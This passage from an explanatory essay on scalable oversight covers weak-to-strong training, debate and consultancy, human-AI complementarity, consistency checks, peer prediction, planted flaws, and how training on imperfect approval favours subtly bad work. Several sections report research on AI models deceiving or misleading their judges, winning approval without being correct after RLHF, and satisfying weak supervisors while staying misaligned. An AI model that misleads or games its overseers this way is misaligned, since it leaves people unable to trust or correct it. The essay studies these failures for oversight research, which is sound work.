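3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

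A high PGR doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement. If the supervisor scores 78%, the student 79.5% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.75, although the student has gained only 1.5 percentage points. PGR also tends to be highest where oversight is easiest. On an image-recognition benchmark, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found a substantial PGR when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the ceiling of 74%, but the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. By that pattern, PGR would be low when people supervise a system far beyond their own ability.

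A student can surpass its supervisor only if it doesn't copy all of the supervisor's mistakes. To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their datasets. With an answer key, they could confirm that the student was usually right when it disagreed with its supervisor. Without one, they couldn't have told whether a student that confidently disagreed was right or wrong. They also couldn't have calculated PGR, because they couldn't have trained the ceiling model.

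### Rewarding truth rather than accuracy

If a judge does well with an AI's help, the protocol may be good at exposing falsehoods, or the AI may simply have been honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for this reason. They propose the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*⊤ − log *p*⊥.

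Here *p*⊤ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent argues for it, and *p*⊥ is the probability it gives to the false answer after an agent argues for that. The two numbers come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A positive value means an agent is more likely to convince the judge by telling the truth than by lying.

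The researchers' example of a protocol that accuracy flatters is one they call OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Suppose that a more sceptical judge gives a true answer 0.7 after hearing the case for it, and a false answer 0.4. The two judges then compare as follows:

| | Trusting judge | Sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a true answer, after an argument for it | 1.0 | 0.7 |
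| Belief in a false answer, after an argument for it | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Average probability on the truth, if the agent is honest 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Average probability on the truth, if the agent is honest 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Agent score difference | 0 | 0.56 |

The trusting judge, OpenTrust, looks much better when the agent is mostly honest. But it gives the agent no reason to stay honest, and its advantage disappears if the agent changes. In a test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have scored very well.

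When two identical debaters speak at the same time, ASD effectively measures the judge's accuracy, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is honest. For consultancy, ASD and accuracy can differ. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared protocols on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the agents. Debate had the highest ASD. Showing the judge a single argument, as a stand-in for training on human ratings, gave an agent no more reason to be truthful than rewarding it for agreeing with the judge's unaided opinion. Consultancy did worse still. The researchers suggest that the judge became easier to manipulate when it could converse with the agent.

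The finding makes debate's wins over consultancy less impressive on tasks like these. It matters less for Michael and colleagues' experiment, because judges there began with almost no idea of the answer and were still right 74% of the time after talking to a consultant.

Measuring ASD requires an answer key, just as measuring accuracy does, because someone has to know which argument was false. Another limitation is that the agents lied because the researchers told them to, and a model that lies for its own reasons might lie differently or better.

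### An easier job for the judge

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts human mediation for cases where a weak judge can't decide between two sophisticated arguments. Two AI consultants with different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise or step. After each exchange, each consultant keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge receives an agreed answer or, if they never agree, a dispute narrower than the original question. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

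Jiang and colleagues' own analysis suggests that the judge contributes little to the improvement. They assume that the judge almost always accepts an answer the consultants agree on. If the consultants usually agree, the result depends mainly on them and only weakly on the judge. The judge will also nearly always accept a wrong answer when the consultants agree on one, a situation the researchers call an agreement trap.

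This makes the protocol similar to OpenTrust. Two consultants who agreed on a lie would be believed as readily as two who agreed on the truth, so the protocol would score low on ASD in those cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate is similarly vulnerable if they don't. Their results support using the method to pool advice from competent and honest systems, but don't show that a weak judge could use it to catch a dishonest one.

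In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ask even less of the weak model, which comments on answers instead of judging them. A strong model answers a question, the weak model writes a critique, and the strong model revises its answer. This raised the strong model's score on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 72.1%. Its score rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, and from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 competition mathematics problems, a gain of two problems.

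Some of the gain may come from the chance to revise rather than from the critique. On the instruction-following test, the researchers also had the strong model revise its answers using bad critiques, chosen where possible because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The strong model solved 77.8% of questions without revising, 88.0% with the bad critiques and 90.8% with ordinary ones, counting a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. On GPQA Diamond, though, bad critiques lowered the score from 74.8% to 68.2% with four attempts per question.

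Jin and colleagues then distil the improvement by training the strong model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. The weak model criticises the new answers, and the process repeats. Jin and colleagues report that the strong model improves over successive rounds. The method looks a lot like amplification and distillation, except that it discards a critique unless the revised answer is correct, and checking this requires an answer key. Developers without a key would have to find another way to keep misleading critiques out of the training data.

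### Help that spreads the helper's mistakes

An assistant that raises people's overall accuracy can still make them worse at noticing its errors. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described how people do better on average with the assistant, but when it is wrong, they do worse than they would have done alone.

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues tested different kinds of help for people checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

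The researchers then showed separate groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared their accuracy on the same 280 sentences. Individuals without help were right 71.3% of the time where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and 61.5% where it was wrong. Those who saw the search results and quoted evidence scored 79.3% and 64.0%, so the evidence helped where the fact-checker was right and did no harm where it was wrong. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict scored 86% where it was right, but significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Over all 280 sentences, this gain and loss roughly cancelled out. Combining the fact-checker with a majority vote of people who had seen only the evidence raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

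When the researchers returned to the same pool of participants, practice had raised individuals' unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and seeing the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate. The task and the kind of help were the same as before, and only the participants' skill had changed.

Two studies in 2026 looked for the same benefits across more kinds of question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources, more than 420 participants and the model GPT-5 mini. Choosing between the human and AI answers by their confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone. On the questions where the AI was least sure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when they saw its two most likely answers,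 slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, people's accuracy did not rise significantly.

Xu and colleagues also tried something close to amplification. The AI divided each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a person, and combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but didn't change on any of three tests of detecting deception. The researchers think the AI split those questions into subtasks about the topic of a conversation rather than about whether a speaker was being deceptive, so a person could answer every subtask correctly and still miss the lie.

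In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked 416 people a total of 3,957 questions on topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Groups without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and Claude often erred on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

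Help reduced that opportunity. When Google's Gemini split up the questions and suggested answers to the parts, the groups' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. On questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, however, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Per 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| | Groups right without help | Groups right with help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini right (about 635 questions) | 493 | about 566 |
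| Gemini wrong (about 365 questions) | 132 | about 80 |
| All questions | 625 | about 645 |

These overseers have improved by the usual measure, but mostly because they agree more often with answers that Gemini already had right. They now catch about 50 fewer of Gemini's mistakes in every 1,000 questions, so they have become worse if their job is to correct Gemini.

One reason may be that people had little left to do. On a dataset of cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mainly reviewed its work. A second form of help, in which Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, had a similar effect. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list rarely picked the right one, doing so only 11% of the time on a lie-detection test. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, help from Sonnet lowered the groups'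 accuracy from 89.7% to 81.2%.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions doesn't establish that the help caused the differences. On two of the datasets, the assistants also couldn't search the web, although the models did when working alone. Still, they found a pattern similar to one in an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which compared separate groups and found that people followed a wrong verdict. The two studies used different tasks and forms of help.

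### From questions with answers to questions without them

To apply any of these results to a transit plan, developers have to assume that a protocol that helps people with checkable questions also helps them with questions nobody can check. This assumption is somewhat plausible because the judge never sees the answer key, so it can't make the judge's work easier. An opponent that exposes misleading arguments about a story might also expose misleading arguments about a bus route.

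Questions with answer keys differ in other ways from questions without them. Bridgers said that her team chose fact-checking partly because factual truth is arguably more objective than judgements of quality or preference. Shi and colleagues considered more than 40 datasets and used eight, accepting a dataset only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate and a model scored below 70% on it. Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of their main comparison because the AI answered 98.3% of it correctly. As models improve, fewer tasks will be hard enough to test them and still have answers that everyone accepts.

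Such screening removes questions where informed people disagree about what counts as a good answer. Clinicians largely share a standard for medical advice, so sandwiching can use them as experts. But two experienced transport planners might agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to give poorer districts more buses or make journeys faster overall, so neither planner's judgment could serve as the answer key for the other's.

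Results often fail to carry over even from one checkable task to another. Debate helped judges who couldn't see an article but did little for judges who lacked ability. Splitting up questions helped with stories but not with deception. In Shi and colleagues' study, showing people several candidate answers raised accuracy by over 30 points on a test about bias but lowered it by 26 on a test of factual questions, perhaps because the assistant couldn't search the web. Researchers found these differences by using answer keys. For an uncheckable task, they would have to guess which checkable task it resembled.

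In some experiments, judges also learned from the answer key. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate, so that those who had fallen for a trick could learn from it. They wanted to see how well people could judge with practice. Someone judging transit plans might have to wait ten years for similar feedback.

Most of the studies also test a fixed protocol, in which advisers follow written instructions. The proposals would train the advisers on the judge's verdicts, so the advisers could learn what persuades that judge. Kenton and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only after such training is complete, and that their experiments provide no direct evidence about it. The 2018 amplification experiments did involve training, but against a program that no argument could persuade. Jin and colleagues also trained a model, using an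 answer key to filter what it learned.

Yang and colleagues (2025), cited by Jin and colleagues, came closer to testing the assumption itself. They found that a strong model can satisfy a weak supervisor on the questions the supervisor understands while remaining misaligned on those it doesn't. They could detect this only because they also had answers to the questions the supervisor didn't understand.

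## What can be checked when no answer key exists?

Developers without an answer key can still catch some of an overseer's mistakes. If an overseer gives a new transit line a 70% chance of opening on time and an 80% chance of opening both on time and within budget, at least one of those numbers is wrong, whatever happens. Researchers have developed several tests that don't need a full set of correct answers, but each misses some kind of mistake.

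### Verdicts that contradict each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned the idea in the transit example into a general method. They look for questions whose correct answers are unknown but must be related in a known way, then check whether a model's answers are related that way. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

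Researchers looked for contradictions in the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect who should win. The researchers transformed 200,000 such positions. The program's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another position, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move its estimate fell to 0%. Even a novice can see these contradictions, so the checks can work when the system is much more capable than the people checking it. Serious contradictions were rare in random positions, but a search designed to find them turned up as many as nine times more.

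The method also works where people disagree about the right decision. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether suspects should get bail, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

When an overseer compares two answers, its preference shouldn't depend on which one comes first. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had language models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. When all six answers came from the same model, and so were probably close in quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 44%. The figure for people was 33%, but different people saw the two orders, so it includes disagreements between them.

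Feng and colleagues also counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a ranking. If a correct ranking exists, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once, so the count is a minimum number of mistakes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it averaged about 4 out of 30 verdicts per question on the harder set. Across thirteen models, the count had a rank correlation of 0.88 with error rates on questions with known answers. Judges seem to contradict themselves partly because they change their criteria from pair to pair. When the researchers had a model write its criteria once per question and use them for every pair, inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1%.

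Verdicts should also stay the same after rewording. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a test of this in which six models judge the safety of responses to about 350 prompts in six languages, without correct verdicts for comparison.

### Consistency and accuracy

Passing these checks would be stronger evidence of improvement if consistent overseers were also accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied this with forecasts, because the answers eventually become known. They measured language models' violations of ten rules of logic and probability and compared them with the models' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are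 better.

The most informative rule was

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

On one set of questions, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores, so more consistent models forecast better. Another rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. On a second set of questions, violations of that rule had a correlation of −0.36 with Brier scores, so models that broke it more tended to forecast slightly better.

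A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always follows the rule about opposites and gives the same answer however the question is worded. But this forecaster breaks the first rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A varied set of checks is therefore harder to pass without knowing anything.

Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to fit a rule, the forecasts broke that rule less often but didn't reliably become more accurate. If developers train an overseer to be consistent, its consistency may therefore no longer indicate accuracy.

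An overseer can also be wrong in the same way every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models give 300 answers a score out of 100, three times each. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. Its scores were also 23 points higher than theirs on average. These are old models, and repeating a question word for word is about the easiest consistency test. But a harder consistency test would also miss a steady bias. For example, if the chance of a cost overrun is really 40%, an overseer that always puts it at 20%, and the chance of no overrun at 80%, is wrong without contradicting itself.

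### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial knowledge to estimate how often an AI system is right. Each multiple-choice question has *K* options, and each option has its own specialist. For each question, the paper proposes asking a randomly chosen specialist whether their option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the answer is known. If the specialist says no, one wrong option is excluded, and the random choice makes each wrong option equally likely to be excluded.

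Let *A* be the system's accuracy, and let *q* be how often it picks the excluded option on the questions that have one.

- When the system is right, which happens with probability *A*, it can't have picked the excluded option.
- When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *A*, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. The chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(*K* − 1).

Therefore *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to

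*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

If there are four options and the system picks the excluded one 10% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. Yin and colleagues instead use the share of questions on which the system avoids the excluded option, which is 0.9 here. Their formula, (*K* − 1) × 0.9 − (*K* − 2), where *K* is the number of options, also gives 0.7.

An exclusion, which identifies one wrong option, carries less information than a known correct answer. For questions with four options, developers need about 386 exclusions to estimate an accuracy of 70% as precisely as they could with 100 known correct answers. They need more exclusions if the questions have more options.

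In one experiment, researchers used 300 exclusions to estimate GPT-5-nano's accuracy on medical exam questions. The estimate averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as the model's accuracy on the whole set. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the estimate averaged 77.0%, close to the model's actual accuracy of 78.0%. But the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points for estimates from 300 correct answers.

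The researchers simulated the experts in these experiments by generating exclusions from the known correct answers, so the exclusions were evenly spread and always right. Real experts might volunteer only the exclusions they find obvious. If they always rule out the most obviously wrong option, and the system never picks it, *q* is 0 and the estimated accuracy is 100%, even if the system is wrong 30% of the time. Experts may also rule out the correct answer by mistake, and a system that makes the same mistake gets credit for avoiding that answer.

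The method also requires a list of options, exactly one of which is correct. Yin and colleagues suggest that developers could put some open-ended problems into this form. For example, engineers looking for a fault in a large system could each say whether it comes from their own component. The options are less clear for deciding whether a transit plan is fair.

### Reports that predict other reports

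When several reviewers have studied the same plan, an informative report from one of them should make it easier to guess what the others wrote. Peer prediction uses this to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then does so again after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

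log P(*Aₜ* given *Aₛ*) − log P(*Aₜ*),

where *Aₛ* is the second participant's answer and *Aₜ* is the answer to be predicted. If *Aₛ* raises the predictor's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is about −0.69. A participant's total combines its scores for predicting all the others.

In principle, the method can reward someone who is right when most others are wrong. A person who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes other people will make, but someone who got it wrong usually can't guess the right answer.

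Telling the truth is rewarded only under certain conditions. The first of two theorems assumes that all participants and predictors start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, which means nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. The second theorem allows starting beliefs to differ within a limit, but requires many participants and predictors drawn from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. Neither theorem covers participants who collude.

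Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions whose answers they set aside. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

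The scores' correlation with accuracy varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The size of the predictor mattered too. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and whether individual answers were right was 0.19 for a predictor with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers and using the best. Developers therefore still need an answer key for some questions, and they have to hope that the predictor they choose also works on questions without one.

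Mistakes the reviewers share are hard to detect this way, because each mistaken report helps to predict the next. Deliberate lies can have a similar effect. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least two participants were lying. Honest answers usually still scored better with a much smaller predictor.

### Flaws put there on purpose

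Someone who plants a mistake in a document knows one thing that is wrong with it, even without knowing whether the rest is right. Researchers have used planted mistakes to test AI systems that review scientific papers, a task much like an overseer's. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. Three others, which used a much larger model, did so in 15% to 21%. The best system sometimes recorded the error in its log but left it out of the final review.

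A reviewer who objected to everything would find every planted flaw, so the test also needs a count of false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy of each paper for this purpose, alongside copies with 177 planted errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which uses 100 errors in ten psychology papers, doesn't measure false alarms.

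Planted flaws also have to resemble natural ones for the results to be good evidence of how an overseer does its ordinary work. The first errors for the psychology test were so basic that AI models quickly reached the top of the scale, and the test's creators had to delete text from the papers to make subtler ones. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a language model proposed the errors, and reviewers had to be able to detect them. Requiring detectability makes the test fair but excludes flaws that are nearly impossible to spot.

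Errors from a standard list may have little to do with a paper's main argument. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to identify the key claims of 623 papers and write errors that undermined those claims. These errors matter more to the paper, but they are still limited to the kinds a language model generates.

People can deliberately plant only flaws they recognise. If transport planners all make the same wrong assumption about how people respond to new roads, none of them will plant it as a flaw. An overseer that shares the assumption could find every planted flaw and still approve bad plans.

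### Waiting for the answer

Sometimes the answer becomes known later. Paleka and colleagues scored their models on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the end of every model's training data, so the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. Developers could test an overseer the same way by asking it to predict the findings of a study that finished after its training data ended.

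Even a fair set of forecasts can make a stronger model look weaker. If its training data ended earlier than another model's, it has less information about recent events and may get a worse Brier score. Developers should therefore compare overseers that had access to the same information when they made their forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. People can already use them to look for contradictions in a model's answers, but can't score most of the forecasts until the outcomes are known.

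An overseer's decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. Fluri and colleagues note that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the court keeps the suspect in jail. Similarly, if a city rejects a good transit plan, nobody finds out how well it would have worked. Some of the overseer's mistakes eventually show up in the plans it approves, but rejecting a good plan leaves no such evidence, so an overseer that is much too strict could have an excellent record.

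### Asking a slower panel

A city could also give a sample of an overseer's verdicts to a panel with more time, more expertise and better records, then count how many the panel upholds. This resembles sandwiching, except that nobody knows whether the panel is right.

There is little direct evidence on slower human panels, but experiments with machines suggest what extra time and extra judges can do. When Fluri and colleagues increased Leela Chess Zero's search eightfold, its inconsistent evaluations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but some remained.

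Extra judges helped less. When Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three strong language models, the results were inconsistent between the two orders on 24.5% of the harder pairs, compared with 25.0% for the best model alone. With three weaker models, the rate fell from 41.5% to 40.0%. Having several copies of a model debate before giving a verdict usually increased inconsistency. Debate raised the rate from 38.6% to 65.1% for a small model, but lowered it from 64.9% to 51.8% for a larger one. These results concern consistency, so they don't show how often a panel would correct a wrong verdict.

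A panel will uphold an overseer's mistake if its members make the same one. An amplified overseer may also notice something the panel misses, and the panel may then wrongly reverse a correct decision.

### Two overseers and one memo

Suppose two city officials assess a memo that recommends free bus travel to reduce car traffic. One works alone and rejects it. The other has AI assistants and approves it. The city wants to know which of them is the better overseer, so it applies all six tests, and adds questions about other memos where this one doesn't supply enough. The council also funds a one-year trial of free travel. The results are:

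| Test | Official alone | Official with assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: probability that the council funds the trial, that bus use rises by at least 20% if it does, and that both happen | 60%, 50% and 50% | 80%, 70% and 56% |
| Partial knowledge: picks an option that a specialist has ruled out, in 200 questions with four options | 30 times | 20 times |
| Peer prediction: probability of another reviewer's report, before and after reading the official's | 30%, then 33% | 30%, then 60% |
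| Planted flaws: number found out of 10, and false alarms on a clean copy | 4 found, 1 false alarm | 8 found, 6 false alarms |
| Delayed answer: squared error of the forecast about bus use, which rises by 22% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Longer review: the panel's decision after a month | Upholds the rejection | Overturns the approval |

The partial-knowledge test can rank the officials because it estimates how often each is right. The official alone picks the excluded option 15% of the time, so the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.15, or 55%, compared with 70% for the official with assistants. If the two officials' mistakes are independent, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily be luck. With 800 questions, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the same difference would be fairly convincing.

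Delayed answers can also rank the two officials, since a lower average error over many forecasts means better forecasting. A single forecast about bus use is very weak evidence. Peer prediction gives the official with assistants a score of log 2, or 0.69, against 0.10 for the other official, but these scores rank them by quality only if the conditions for honest reporting hold. If the other reviewer used the same AI assistants, the high score may only reflect both reports repeating the same suggestion.

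Checking for consistency can only reveal errors here. Two of the first official's figures imply that the probability of both events is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The third figure differs, so at least one of the three is wrong. The second official's figures are consistent, but they could all be wrong. If the city compared many overseers on many checks, how often each one failed might help to rank them, at least until the overseers started practising for the checks.

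Both officials make mistakes on the test with planted flaws. The one with assistants misses fewer flaws but raises more false alarms, so even on this test, the city can't rank them without deciding how many unnecessary objections it would accept to catch one more flaw. The test also doesn't measure whether they would catch flaws the city didn't think to plant. For example, the memo's real weakness might be that most of the new passengers would otherwise have walked, so free travel would hardly reduce traffic. The higher bus use in the trial doesn't reveal this either, because the forecast was about passengers rather than cars.

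The panel finds the weakness in travel surveys and overturns the approval. That exposes a fault in the second official's verdict if that official had also assumed the passengers would come from cars. It doesn't show that the first official is the better overseer, since that official may have rejected the memo for a bad reason. The city would need many verdicts to rank the two by how often the panel upholds them, and it would have to treat the panel's decisions as correct. The panel could still be wrong about this memo, or it could be right about the traffic and disagree with the second official about priorities. An official who knew the passengers would otherwise have walked might still approve free travel because it helps people who can't afford the fare.

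## When does an overseer win approval without deciding better?

Suppose the city in the last example trains its AI assistants on which memos its officials approve. One official approved the memo on free bus travel even though most of the new passengers would otherwise have walked. Training on that approval would teach the assistants to write more memos like it. Likewise, people who keep the overseer whose verdicts they like best are selecting for verdicts that look right to them.

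### What selection does to mistakes

Suppose 60% of an assistant's memos are good, 30% are plainly bad and 10% are subtly bad. An official approves 80% of the good memos, 10% of the plainly bad ones and 90% of the subtly bad ones. The official approves subtly bad memos slightly more often than good ones because a good memo has to include what could go wrong.

In each round of training, multiply the share of each kind by its approval rate, then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. The first round turns 60, 30 and 10 into 48, 3 and 9, which rescale to 80%, 5% and 15%. Later rounds work the same way:

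| Rounds of training | Good | Plainly bad | Subtly bad | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 15% | 78% |
| 2 | 82% | 1% | 17% | 81% |
| 10 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 84% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 64% | 86% |
| 30 | 15% | 0% | 85% | 89% |

The first two rounds of training improve the assistant by removing the plainly bad memos. After that, training selects almost entirely on the official's slight preference for subtly bad memos over good ones. Approval rises throughout, so someone who tracked only approval would think the assistant was still improving.

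The official's standards never change, but he or she judges 76% of the original memos correctly and only 20% of the memos produced after thirty rounds. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards.

The outcome depends on which kind of memo the official approves more often. If the official approved 80% of both good and subtly bad memos, the share of good memos would level off at six in seven, however long training continued. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up such a case with a language model that must produce twelve digits. The automatic checker tests only the last two, so an answer with only those two correct gets the same reward as a fully correct one.

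If the official approved only 70% of subtly bad memos, the share of good ones would instead rise towards 100%. An overseer can therefore make many mistakes and still be useful for training, as long as it approves good work more often than every kind of bad work the system can produce. A more capable system can produce more kinds of bad work, so an overseer may stop meeting this condition as the system improves.

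### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affected approval and correctness separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used one reward model trained on judgements of that task and another trained on general preferences. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

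The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, on 250 questions per task. The judges had three minutes for each answer and could read the story, or ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
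|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

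Wen and colleagues presented this as something ordinary training does by itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could usually tell which answer was right, so training could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded.

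Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The original researchers told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper had not mentioned this, though they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

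The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the facts that decide the question. When someone rates a transit plan on the day it arrives, the rating often can't depend on those facts either.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar divergence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements, and used more empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers.

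### Persuasion

A system can also win approval by persuading its judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

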